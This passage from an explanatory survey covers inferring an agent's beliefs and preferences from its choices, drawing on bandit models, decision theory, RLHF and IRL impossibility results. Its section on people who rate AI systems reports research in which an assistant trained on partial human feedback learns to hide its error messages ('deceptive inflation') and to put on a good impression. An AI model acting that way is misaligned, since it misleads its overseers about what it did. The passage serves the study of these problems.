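Here q is the probability of pulling arm a, μ is the agent's estimate of its payoff and σ is the agent's uncertainty about that estimate. The function v rises from 0 to 1, and κ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The observer can calculate σ from the pulls alone, given the spread of the agent's prior and the noise in the payoffs, because in this model uncertainty depends on how often the agent has pulled each arm and not on what came out. Running v backwards then gives the believed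 gap, and κ cancels:

$$\mu_1-\mu_2=\sigma_1v^{-1}(q_1)-\sigma_2v^{-1}(q_2)$$

Suppose two arms each have σ = 0.2 and v is the cumulative normal distribution. An agent that pulls the first arm 80% of the time believes it is better by 0.34. If the observer misjudges the 80% as 79%, the estimate of this gap changes by only 0.014. At 99%, the believed gap is 0.93, and misjudging the 99% as 98% changes the estimate by 0.11, about eight times as much. As the agent settles on one arm, very different beliefs produce almost the same behaviour. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the rounds in which the agent is still exploring, which become a smaller share of the record as it learns.

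The observer also has to know the agent's choice probabilities, which a single pull doesn't reveal. In the simplest version, the agent keeps its probabilities fixed for a batch of pulls while the observer counts its choices. The simulations used batches of 500 to 2,000 pulls, far more than most people would make before reconsidering.

Kong, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards*, try instead to learn only which option is best in each situation. Their method discards the early rounds, which Guo and colleagues found so informative, because exploration obscures the best option, and it imitates the agent's choices in the later rounds. In a run of 10,000 rounds, it discards about the first 4,000. The loss from following the imitated choices shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds, about as fast as the learner's own loss, though the observer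 never sees a reward. However, the proof assumes that after the discarded rounds the agent is right more often than wrong in every situation. If early bad luck has led the agent to settle on the worse option, the observer will copy that mistake.

Other work varies what the observer assumes about how the agent learns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose average regret shrinks to zero and agents that converge to softmax choice. It proves guarantees for some inference methods and impossibility results for others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) goes beyond bandits to agents whose actions change their situation, but requires the observer to know how fast the agent learns.

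### An agent that never explores

All of these methods can recover the true payoff only if the agent has tried to find it. If the agent never pulls an arm, the lower bound of Guo and colleagues stays at one sixteenth of the payoff scale, however long the record grows. The ten chocolates in the last row of the first table, by themselves, are evidence only of what the agent believes the lever holds.

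An observer may still draw a conclusion about the lever from an agent's refusals, but only by assuming something about where agents get their beliefs. Suppose the lever is equally likely to be full or empty, nine agents in ten know which, and the tenth is always sure that it is empty. If an agent refuses ten times, the chance that it is mistaken is then about 9%. If only half of all agents know and the rest are always sure that the lever is empty, the chance rises to 33%.

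## What if the observer does not know what the agent wants?

Most of the calculations so far assumed that the observer knows how much the agent values champagne. Without that knowledge, the observer can infer very little about the agent's beliefs from a single choice.

Suppose two agents have one turn each. The keen agent loves champagne (H = 20) but doubts that the mystery arm holds any (p = 0.3). The hopeful agent thinks that it probably does (p = 0.6) but likes champagne only half as much (H = 10). Both expect 6 from the mystery arm, so both pull it when the known arm is worth less than 6 and refuse it when the known arm is worth more. If they make softmax errors, they make them equally often. Only the product pH affects a one-turn choice between these arms, so the observer cannot tell the two agents apart, however many such choices it sees.

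### Separating belief from taste with a longer horizon

With more turns, the two agents' break-even values move apart. For a prize worth H, the earlier formula for this point of indifference becomes

$$c=\frac{pHT}{pT+1-p}$$

| Turns left | Keen agent (p = 0.3, H = 20) | Hopeful agent (p = 0.6, H = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 13.6 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 16.2 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 19.5 | 9.9 |

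With ten turns and a known arm worth 12, the keen agent tries the lever and the hopeful agent doesn't. Over a long horizon the cost of one trial hardly matters, so the break-even value approaches H for any p above zero. An observer who has found the break-even value for one turn, b₁, and for T turns, b_T, can solve for both unknowns:

$$p=\frac{T\,b_1/b_T-1}{T-1},\qquad H=\frac{b_1}{p}$$

For the keen agent, 10 × 6 / 16.2 is 3.7, so p = 2.7 / 9 = 0.3 and H = 6 / 0.3 = 20. Small measurement errors have a limited effect on these estimates. An observer who misjudged 16.2 as 15 would infer p = 0.33 and H = 18.

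To find a break-even value, the observer has to see the agent choose against known arms of different values. Varying only the horizon isn't enough. If the known arm is always worth 10, the keen agent and an agent with p = 0.7 and H = 11.8 both start trying the lever once they have three turns, so they make the same choice at every horizon. A known arm worth 15 would let the observer tell them apart, because the keen agent would try the lever when it had more than seven turns and the other agent never would.

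The method depends above all on the agent planning optimally. A greedy agent's break-even value is pH at every horizon, so the keen and hopeful agents would still look the same if both were greedy. If an agent looks ahead but not far enough, the observer makes a less obvious error. Suppose the keen agent has ten turns but plans as if it had three. Its break-even value is then 11.25. An observer who assumes full planning infers p = 0.48 and H = 12.5, which overestimates the agent's optimism and underestimates how much it likes champagne.

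The observer also assumes that the agent knows how many turns each game has, starts each game with the same belief, and enjoys the tenth glass as much as the first. If the agent tires of champagne, a long horizon adds less to the value of a trial, and the observer again overestimates p.

### What choice probabilities reveal

Economists face the same problem in dynamic discrete choice models, which they use to infer preferences from decisions made over time. Rawat and Rust start from softmax choice, where the logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities, divided by α, equals the difference in value between the options. An agent that takes chocolate 69% of the time has a log ratio of log(0.69/0.31), or 0.8. If α = 0.2, the two arms differ in value by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The observer can infer this difference, but not that the two values are 10 and 6, or that the 6 came from 0.3 × 20.

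An observer can have far fewer measurements than unknowns. With ten situations and two actions, the observer can measure ten independent choice probabilities. Rawat and Rust count 211 free numbers in the model behind those probabilities, of which 200 describe what the agent thinks each action leads to, one is the discount factor, and ten are rewards.

An explanation without beliefs can even fit the choices perfectly. The observer sets the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of its probability, here −0.37 for chocolate and −1.17 for the mystery arm. Under the standard softmax equations with one unit of noise, the future is worth zero in every situation, so the agent's expectations about it make no difference. This account fails when circumstances change. If the keen agent gets ten turns instead of one, it starts trying the lever, which the fitted rewards give the observer no reason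 to expect.

An observer can confuse patience with optimism, as well as with a firm prior. Suppose champagne is worth 20 to two agents with no fixed horizon. One has p = 0.3 and values the next turn at 0.9 times this one, and the other has p = 0.46 and values it at 0.8 times this one. Both have a break-even value of 16.2.

Rawat and Rust describe several kinds of extra information that help. One is an "anchor action", whose reward the observer knows in every situation, as with chocolate here. A mistake about that reward can distort the inferred rewards even though the model still fits every choice. One such mistake in the lever example is to think every known payoff is worth twice its real value. The inferred H is then twice what it should be, but p is unchanged because its formula uses only a ratio of break-even values.

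Observing the agent in more than one environment also helps. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that an observer can recover rewards, up to a constant, from behaviour in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. They also report a result by Yao and colleagues (2024) that demonstrators with different planning horizons reveal both their rewards and their discount factors. In both results, the observer already knows how the environment works. If the agent may be wrong about the environment, the observer needs to hold something else fixed, most naturally the reward.

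### Inferring beliefs when the reward is known

If an observer knows that champagne is worth 20, a one-turn break-even value of 6 gives p = 0.3. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024), mentioned earlier, applies this reasoning to professional servers, who choose between the receiver's left, right and body. A server who uses all three directions regularly, with little randomness, must think that they offer nearly equal chances of winning, but according to match records they often don't.

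For each pair of players, Anderson and colleagues estimate the probability that a serve in each direction lands in and the probability that the server then wins the rally. They estimate both twice, once from what happened on court and once from a model in which the server chooses the best direction given his beliefs. They treat the second set of probabilities as an estimate of those beliefs. To fit the model, they also have to decide whether the server maximises his chance of winning the whole service game or only the current point. The table compares the share of service games that each server won with the share implied by his inferred beliefs.

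| Server and receiver | Games won | Implied if he plans the whole game | Implied if he plans the current point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federer to Nadal | 79.6% | 74.9% | 83.0% |
| Nadal to Federer | 78.6% | 64.1% | 80.7% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72.1% | 58.4% | 71.8% |
| Agassi to Sampras | 87.4% | 71.5% | 85.3% |

An observer could conclude from the same serves either that Murray was badly pessimistic or that he judged his overall chances about right. Anderson and colleagues prefer the shorter horizon in most cases because it fits the data better. They conclude that the servers' main failing is inaccurate beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths rather than an inability to plan. They estimate that Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by choosing serve directions better, at least until Djokovic adapted.

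The model uses the same probabilities to explain both the directions a server chose and the results of those serves. The inferred beliefs are therefore partly a compromise, because the results pull them towards the truth. Even when the reward is as clear as winning, then, the inferred beliefs depend on an assumption about planning.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) infer a different kind of belief, about how a machine responds to its controls. They ask a person to perform tasks with known goals, then look for the assumptions about physics that would make the person's actions nearly optimal. If a pilot keeps braking too late to reach a known landing site, the pilot may think the craft falls more slowly than it does.

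Knowing a single goal isn't enough to identify an agent's beliefs, because the observer can explain any action by supposing the agent thinks every action leads to that goal. For example, an agent that wants champagne might pull any lever if it thought every lever gave champagne. Reddy and colleagues guard against this by using several tasks, so that the agent's inferred beliefs about what its actions do must explain attempts to reach different places. They also try restricting these beliefs to outcomes that some action could really produce. In simulations, more tasks made the inferred beliefs more accurate. Estimating goals and beliefs together recovered the goals better than chance, but much worse than learning the beliefs first on tasks with known goals.

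Reddy and colleagues then tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites was a separate task. Players crashed often, and according to the method, they were playing as though the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers used this result to build an assistant that inferred where a player expected an action to lead, then chose the action that would actually lead there. With its help, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

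This is encouraging but indirect evidence about beliefs, since nobody knows what the players believed about the physics. The assistant also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might help a player whatever they believed. Reddy and colleagues also acknowledge that people may know the true physics but plan with a simpler version because the true one is too hard to think through.

### Bets that cancel out taste

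An observer can also separate belief from taste in a single turn by changing the alternative to the lever. Suppose the agent can either pull the lever or spin a wheel that gives the same champagne with a known probability t. The lever is worth pH and the wheel is worth tH, so H cancels and the agent chooses the lever if p is greater than t. The keen agent switches to the wheel when t passes 0.3 and the hopeful agent switches when t passes 0.6, although they behave identically when the alternative is chocolate.

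Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of choice relies on a similar separation. Savage defines an act as assigning a consequence to each possible state of the world. If a person's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, the person behaves as though maximising expected utility, with one probability for each state and one utility for each consequence. An observer can learn which of two events the person thinks more likely by offering a choice between bets that pay the same prize on each, and can learn the person's tastes by varying the prize while keeping the event fixed.

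Lu (2016), in *Random Choice and Private Information*, extends this to an agent whose beliefs vary because it receives information that the observer can't see. Suppose the agent gets a private tip every morning. On half of the mornings the tip leaves it with p = 0.2, and on the other half with p = 0.7. The observer offers it the lever or the wheel many times at each value of t:

| Wheel's chance of champagne | How often the agent picks the lever |
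|---|---|
| below 0.2 | always |
| between 0.2 and 0.7 | half of the time |
| above 0.7 | never |

The frequency drops at the two beliefs the agent holds, and the size of each drop shows how often it holds that belief. The known gambles are called test acts. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) restates the procedure and shows that it works however the agent breaks ties. When there are more than two states, the observer varies what the bet pays in each, and the resulting curves together determine the whole distribution of beliefs.

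Test acts can distinguish the main agents in the running example. Suppose someone refills the lever at random, so that it holds champagne on 45% of mornings. An informed agent picks the lever on 45% of mornings at every value of t between 0 and 1. An agent that gets no tips but knows the odds always picks the lever when t is below 0.45 and never when t is above 0.45. An agent that is sure the lever is empty always picks the wheel. An observer who also knows what the lever held can check how reliable the agent's beliefs are, which Lu lists as one use of the theory. For example, if the lever is full on only half of the mornings when the agent has p = 0.7, the agent trusts its tips too much.

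The procedure needs very many choices, made while the agent's tastes and sources of information stay the same. A conference draft of *Random Choice and Private Information* assumes that all the relevant choices are available and leaves incomplete data to later work. Some motives also can't be detected from these choices. Cheung and Wang describe a doctor who fears blame for rejecting a treatment that later turns out to have been the best. The fear doesn't change which available treatment the doctor chooses, but it may make the doctor prefer not to have an experimental treatment available. An observer can detect the fear only by seeing which sets of options the doctor prefers, as well as what the doctor chooses from them.

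### When the value of a prize depends on the state

Savage's theory and the wheel both assume that a prize is worth the same in every state of the world. Karni (2008) argues in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* that this assumption is a convention, which choices in Savage's framework can neither confirm nor refute. Someone who pays a high price for health insurance may think they are likely to fall ill, or may have more use for money when ill.

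Karni's argument is a short piece of algebra. Take any agent with probabilities π(s) and utilities u(x). Multiply the probability of each state by a positive number γ(s), rescale so that the probabilities sum to one, and divide every utility in that state by the same γ(s):

$$\hat\pi(s)=\frac{\pi(s)\,\gamma(s)}{E(\gamma)},\qquad \hat u(x,s)=\frac{u(x)}{\gamma(s)}$$

The two changes cancel, leaving the ranking of every act as it was. Applying this to the keen agent with γ = 3.5 when the lever is full and 1 when it is empty gives a "moody" agent, whose enjoyment depends on what the lever holds:

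| | Keen agent | Moody agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the lever is full | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Champagne when the lever is full | 20 | 5.7 |
| Chocolate when the lever is full | 10 | 2.9 |
| Chocolate when the lever is empty | 10 | 10 |

A longer horizon doesn't help the observer tell the keen agent from the moody one. Over ten turns, trying the lever is worth 123 to the keen agent and chocolate is worth 100. For the moody agent, both values are divided by 1.75, giving 70.3 and 57.1, so it makes the same choice. The wheel doesn't separate them either. If the moody agent values champagne at 20 when the lever is empty, it switches to the wheel at t = 0.3, although it believes p = 0.6. Learning from outcomes doesn't help, because Bayes' rule keeps the factor γ through every update.

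The moody agent is far-fetched, because it would have to enjoy chocolate less than a third as much whenever the other lever was full, even without knowing that it was. An observer can reasonably assume that this doesn't happen with levers. But the same problem can arise with ordinary money. Suppose a pound will buy either one dollar or two, and an agent ranks bets by their expected value in dollars, giving each exchange rate a probability of one half. An observer who assumes that the agent cares about pounds can explain the same choices by inferring that the agent gives a probability of two thirds to the pound buying two dollars. The inferred belief depends on which currency the observer assumes has a constant value to the agent.

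To get round this, an observer needs a different kind of evidence. Karni lets the agent influence what happens, as a person does by exercising to avoid heart disease, and lets it receive news before it acts. Some bet on the person's health would leave them equally well off whether or not they fell ill. Under that bet, news about their risk shouldn't change how strongly they prefer one action to another. Their choices can reveal which bet has this property, and the observer can then use that bet as the constant prize that Savage had to assume. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) instead adds a second set of preferences, over lotteries that determine both the state and the prize. These preferences could separate utility from belief, but a real observer can rarely offer anyone a lottery over whether they fall ill.

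The observer can also change how much the agent knows. Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, shows that random choices under two information treatments can identify both beliefs and state-dependent utilities if one treatment is strictly more informative than the other. In the lever example, suppose the observer watches the agent face many levers, some without a look inside and some after a full look. After looking, the agent finds 30% of the levers full. A Bayesian agent's belief before looking should equal the average of the beliefs it expects to hold afterwards. The keen agent's belief of 0.3 passes this test, and the moody agent's belief of 0.6 fails it.

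However, the illustration works only if the agent's expectations match how often levers are actually full. A moody agent that wrongly expected 60% of them to be full would have consistent beliefs and make the same choices. The observer has ruled out such an agent by assuming that the agent isn't mistaken, but whether it is mistaken is often what the observer is trying to learn.

### A poker player with opposite goals

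An observer who doesn't know the agent's goal may even infer the opposite of what the agent believes. One example from debates about AI alignment is the last hand of a poker game. Alice has four tens and can lose only if Bob holds the two cards that would give him a straight flush. She can call (match his bet to see his cards) or fold (give up the hand). She may want to win money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to lose as much as she can so that he will be in a good mood later.

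| | Alice thinks Bob has the winning cards | Alice thinks he doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to win money | Fold | Call |
| She wants to lose money | Call | Fold |

She would make the same choice if both her belief and her goal were reversed. Asking her may not help, since people have good reasons to hide both poker strategy and romantic interest. Her earlier play may not reveal her goal either, because she might have played hard all evening to make Bob's final victory more satisfying.

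Both explanations of a fold predict it equally well, but they needn't be equally plausible. Suppose that 95% of players in Alice's position want to win, and that 10% think their opponent has the winning cards, regardless of what they want. The probability that Alice wants to win and thinks she is beaten is 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095, and the probability that she wants to lose and thinks she is ahead is 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. After a fold, the observer should therefore put the chance that she wants to win at 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or about 68%. After a call, the same calculation gives 99.4%.

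The observer could learn more by watching hands in which Alice's belief isn't in doubt. If she holds cards that nobody can beat, a call shows that she wants to win and a fold shows that she wants to lose. If she is unsure what Bob holds, the observer can still infer her goal from how her choices change with the size of the pot, without knowing exactly what she believes. A larger pot makes calling more attractive if she wants to win and less attractive if she wants to lose.

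Both of these tests assume that Alice has the same goal in every hand. Someone determined to defend the ambiguity could always give her a new goal for the last hand, or a more elaborate plan. Each addition makes the explanation less likely to begin with, so the example doesn't show that goals and beliefs are hopelessly entangled in ordinary cases. It shows that the observer needs some assumption about how goals carry over from one choice to the next. (If the agent may also plan in any way at all, including always choosing what it likes least, the ambiguity is much harder to remove.)

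### People who rate AI systems

Developers of AI systems face a version of this problem when they learn a reward from human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two examples of a system's behaviour, and developers fit a reward that explains which one the raters prefer. Here the agent is the rater, whose preference depends on what they want, but also on what they think happened and what they expect to happen next.

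Suppose a rater compares two short clips of a robot at the levers. In one, the robot takes a chocolate. In the other, it puts its hand on the mystery lever and the clip ends. A rater who values champagne at 20 and thinks there is a 60% chance that the lever gives champagne expects 12 from the unfinished pull, so they prefer that clip to the chocolate worth 10. If the developers assume that raters judge only what a clip shows, they will conclude that touching the lever is worth more than chocolate. A robot trained on that reward might keep touching the lever even if it was empty.

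*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes interpreting such choices by the "bootstrapped return", which is the reward within the clip plus the rater's estimate of the reward that will follow. The paper compares this with two other models. The partial return counts only the reward within the clip. The cumulative advantage measures how much better or worse each action was than the rater would have expected from that situation. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, for a broad class of preferences, a learner using the bootstrapped return can recover a reward that leads to the right behaviour even if the rater's beliefs about the environment are wrong. A learner can do the same from choices based on cumulative advantage only if the rater's beliefs are correct.

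The lever example suggests why this can work. When two clips end in the same situation, the rater expects the same future after both, so those expectations cancel and the preference reflects what happened in the clips. When the clips end in different situations, the preference also reflects the rater's expectations, which the learner can isolate by accounting for the reward. With enough varied comparisons, the learner can estimate the reward and the expectations separately. This still assumes that raters judge a clip by adding its reward to the value of the future they expect after it.

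A rater may also be wrong about what has already happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) studies raters who see only part of a system's behaviour. Suppose an assistant installs some software. The rater values success at 10 and failure at 0, but sees only a log, and thinks that a log without errors means success 90% of the time. They then value a clean log at 9, even if the assistant failed and hid the error messages. Training on these ratings gives the assistant a reason to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call this behaviour deceptive inflation, and prove conditions under which training on such feedback produces it. They also describe overjustification, in which a system puts effort into making a good impression, though the rater wouldn't want that effort if they could see everything.

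If the developers know what the rater believes on seeing each log, they can try to work backwards. Writing S for the value of success and F for the value of a hidden failure, and setting a visible failure at 0, the clean log gives

$$0.9\,S+0.1\,F=9$$

This fits S = 10 and F = 0, but it also fits S = 9 and F = 9, which would mean the rater doesn't mind hidden failures. Suppose the rater sometimes sees a vaguer log, thinks there is a 50% chance it means success, and values it at 5. Then 0.5S + 0.5F = 5, and only S = 10 and F = 0 fits both equations. As with the two horizons at the start, the observer separates the rater's beliefs from their values by finding cases in which the two combine differently. Lang and colleagues show that feedback sometimes determines the rater's values up to a constant in this way, but that in other realistic cases some ambiguity remains no matter how much feedback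 the developers collect.

The calculation also depends on having the rater's beliefs right. If the rater really thinks a clean log means success only 75% of the time, and still thinks the vaguer log means success half the time, the same two ratings imply S = 13 and F = −3. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore look for ways to rely less on an exact model of the rater. They analyse a looser condition, which requires only that the learner's model be rich enough to cover the rater's actual beliefs. They suggest that the internal representations of large AI models, suitably adapted, might provide such a model, because they may already contain the features people use to judge what a system has done.

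## What if the agent plans badly or forgets?

Most of the inferences so far assume the agent plans sensibly. A greedy agent looks only one pull ahead. With p = 0.3 and ten turns, it takes ten chocolates where a good planner would try the lever, so its choices are the same as those of an agent that is sure the lever is empty.

### Greed or pessimism

*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, the source of the running example, compares two observers of a refusal, in which the agent takes chocolate on the first turn. Both know that the agent gives champagne a 30% chance and values it at 20, but they don't know how much it likes chocolate. One observer assumes that the agent plans optimally. The other thinks there is a 40% chance that it considers only the next pull, and a 60% chance that it looks two to ten turns ahead.

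The book plots the observers' estimates for different horizons. These averages follow from its settings:

| Turns the agent has | Value of chocolate, assuming optimal planning | Value of chocolate, allowing for greed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.5 | 14.6 |
| 5 | 17.7 | 15.0 |
| 9 | 19.0 | 15.0 |

The first observer reasons that a longer horizon makes a trial more attractive, so an agent that still refuses must like chocolate very much. The second observer can explain the refusal by short-sightedness instead. As the horizon grows, it hardly changes its estimate for chocolate and lowers its estimate of how far ahead the agent looks, from 2.9 turns to 2.3.

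Greed causes the same trouble when the agent's tastes are known and its belief is hidden. Suppose chocolate is worth 10, champagne is worth 20, and every p between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first. After one refusal, the observer's average estimate of p depends on how common greedy agents are:

| Turns left | No agents are greedy | One in twenty is greedy | Half are greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
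| 10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

With 100 turns left, a good planner refuses only if its p is below 1/101, so its refusal would be strong evidence of pessimism. But a greedy agent refuses whenever p is below 0.5, which is half the time, so a refusal mostly suggests that the agent is greedy. Even if only one agent in twenty is greedy, a refusal raises the chance that this one is greedy to 73%. A longer horizon therefore stops helping the observer measure p.

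An agent can also look far ahead and still never try the lever. In hyperbolic discounting, a common model of procrastination, value falls steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that. Suppose the agent divides the value of anything d turns away by 1 + d. With p = 0.3 and ten turns left, it rates trying the lever now at 1.8 more than staying with chocolate, and trying it next turn at 2.3 more, because it minds giving up a chocolate less when that is a turn away. So it waits, and next turn it puts off the trial again for the same reason. With four turns left, a trial no longer seems worthwhile. The agent refuses the lever on all ten turns, although on each of the first six it meant to try it on the next.

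Steinhardt and Evans showed in 2017 how this can mislead an observer. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. After six days, an observer who assumes she plans optimally, with some random noise, is very confident that she doesn't care about the paper. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident of this. In the online book's ten-day version, with two days left, the first observer gives her a 0.5% chance of doing the work at the last minute, and the second gives her about 20%. When she does finish, the first observer has to attribute her whole series of choices to noise.

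### Any behaviour fits many planners

Adding greed and procrastination to the list of candidates helps, but the list could be longer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone when to stop adding to it. They define a planner as any rule f that turns a reward R into behaviour π, so that f(R) = π. The planner includes the agent's biases, false beliefs and limited foresight. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward. Observed behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward.

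Here are five pairs that fit ten chocolates equally well:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes chocolate whatever the reward is | None for anything |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for taking chocolate, 0 for the mystery arm |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for taking chocolate, 0 for the mystery arm |
| Plans well, with p = 0.05 | Chocolate 10, champagne 20 |
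| Plans as badly as possible, with p = 0.05 | Chocolate −10, champagne −20 |

Inverse reinforcement learning always leaves some ambiguity about the reward. If the agent is optimal, an observer can reduce this ambiguity by watching it in many environments. This may not help if the agent might plan badly, because the planner can be a rule that covers whatever the agent does in each environment. The theorem holds even if the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation.

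Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Their argument against using it here has three steps:

1. Given any planner and reward that fit, a short extra program can apply one to the other and produce the behaviour. The behaviour is therefore never much more complex than the pair.
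2. Another short program can turn the behaviour into any of the first three pairs in the table. For the second pair, for instance, it gives a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else.
3. So each of these odd pairs is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits:

$$K(\text{odd pair})\le K(\text{simplest fitting pair})+c$$

The constant c is the length of the extra programs. A short program can also reverse the signs of both the planner and the reward, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.

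Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the odd ones. They don't prove this, but they give examples, such as an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic planner would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right pair had the shortest program.

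*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that draws on the paper, compares this with two physical theories that make identical predictions. An engineer can use either theory, but the choice between preferences can matter a great deal. A system that served the agent according to the last row of the table would try to keep the agent away from both chocolate and champagne.

### How far modest assumptions help

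Armstrong and Mindermann accept the objection that people judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. They infer that people share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They hope that a few of these "normative assumptions" will be enough and that the rest can be learned from data.

This works well against the strangest pairs. If the observer assumes that a planner generally serves whatever reward it has, it can exclude the first, third and fifth rows of the table. The second row is harder to exclude, because an agent that enjoys taking chocolate loses nothing by taking it. To exclude that row, the observer needs an assumption about rewards, such as that champagne is worth 20 to the agent.

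These assumptions still don't separate a greedy agent with p = 0.3 from a good planner with p = 0.05, and both are ordinary kinds of agent. An observer who considers planning errors unlikely will favour the good planner, but the preference comes from that assumption, not from the refusals.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested two sets of modest assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Both sets assume that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks. The first adds that the demonstrator is close to optimal, and the second adds that the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks. In the lever example, the second set would let the observer first watch the agent face a lever with known odds. If the agent refuses a 30% chance of champagne with ten turns left, it is probably greedy, and the observer can take that into account when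 interpreting its later refusals.

The demonstrators were simulated agents moving around 14 × 14 grids, in which seven squares gave rewards or penalties. Some planned well, and others were short-sighted, discounted hyperbolically or misjudged probabilities. Each type also had a noisy version, for twelve demonstrators in all. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a demonstrator's planning and then used it to work backwards to the reward. The scores are the percentage of the maximum reward that a good planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward:

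| Demonstrator | Exact planner, assumed optimal | Network, assumed optimal | Network, some rewards known | Network, starts near optimal | Network, no such start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98.1 | 87.3 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 2.6 |
| Short-sighted | 87.5 | 82.8 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 2.6 |
| Overconfident | 97.5 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 2.6 |
| Optimal but noisy | 8.7 | 8.5 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 2.6 |
| Average of all twelve | 71.9 | 67.0 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 2.6 |

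The last column shows that the version that did not assume a near-optimal demonstrator inferred an almost worthless reward, as the impossibility result would lead one to expect. Yet when the walls moved and the rewards stayed where they were, this version correctly predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version that started near optimal. An observer who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one with the worse estimate of the reward.

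Either extra assumption largely fixed the problem, but Shah and colleagues were cautious because their network planned imprecisely. With the optimal demonstrator, the harm from this imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Learning did better on average than that comparison suggests, since the exact planner did badly with several noisy demonstrators. A bigger weakness is the assumption that a person plans the same way across tasks. Someone might save carefully for retirement but order the same dinner every week without considering the alternatives.

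### What a wrong model costs

If an observer has to assume something about the planner, a wrong assumption can make it misjudge what the agent wants. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who thinks they knew it was closed concludes that they wanted a walk. In another example, someone keeps forgetting their passwords, and the observer concludes that they like resetting them. In 2017, Steinhardt and Evans also expected systems to struggle to recognise actions in video and text. AI models have since become much better at this, but recognising that someone walked to a café still doesn't show what they knew about its opening hours.

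Steinhardt and Evans also describe a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. An observer who thinks the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly, and could easily do better than an observer who understands the goal but gets a few details wrong. As with Shah and colleagues' network, an observer can predict most of the choices without understanding them.

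Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how wrong models of an agent affect reward inference, using simulated agents whose true rewards they knew. They introduced one bias at a time, such as short-sightedness or optimism, each by changing a different part of an optimal planner's calculation. An observer who treated a biased agent as rational but noisy could do worse than one who ignored its behaviour and kept the starting probabilities. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one who assumed only noise.

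When the observer had the right model, some biased agents revealed more about their reward than rational ones. In one test, a simulated driver had to merge into traffic, and the observer started with four equally likely rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing and still gave the true reward a probability of about 25%. A driver who planned three steps ahead sometimes swerved off the road to overtake, but only when speed mattered enough under its reward. With this driver, the observer typically gave the true reward a probability of about 50%.

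In the lever example, a good planner with 100 turns left tries the mystery arm unless p is below 1/101, so its first choice is nearly always the same. If every p is equally likely at first, that choice carries only 0.08 bits of information about p. A greedy agent tries the arm only if p is above 0.5, so its choice carries a full bit. But the observer gets this extra information only by knowing that the agent is greedy.

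Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a bleaker conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They show that even a tiny error about the agent's discount factor can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. For example, suppose that entering a room gives a reward of 900 and leaving it on the next turn gives a penalty of 1,000. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 counts rewards and penalties on the next turn at 0.9 of their size, so the two cancel exactly and it neither seeks out the room nor avoids it. An observer who thinks the discount factor is 0.91 expects the agent to count a visit as a loss of 10, the value of a whole chocolate. To explain why the agent doesn't avoid the room, the observer has to infer an extra reward of 10 that isn't there. If the reward and penalty were both a hundred times larger, the same error about the discount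 factor would lead the observer to infer an extra reward of 1,000.

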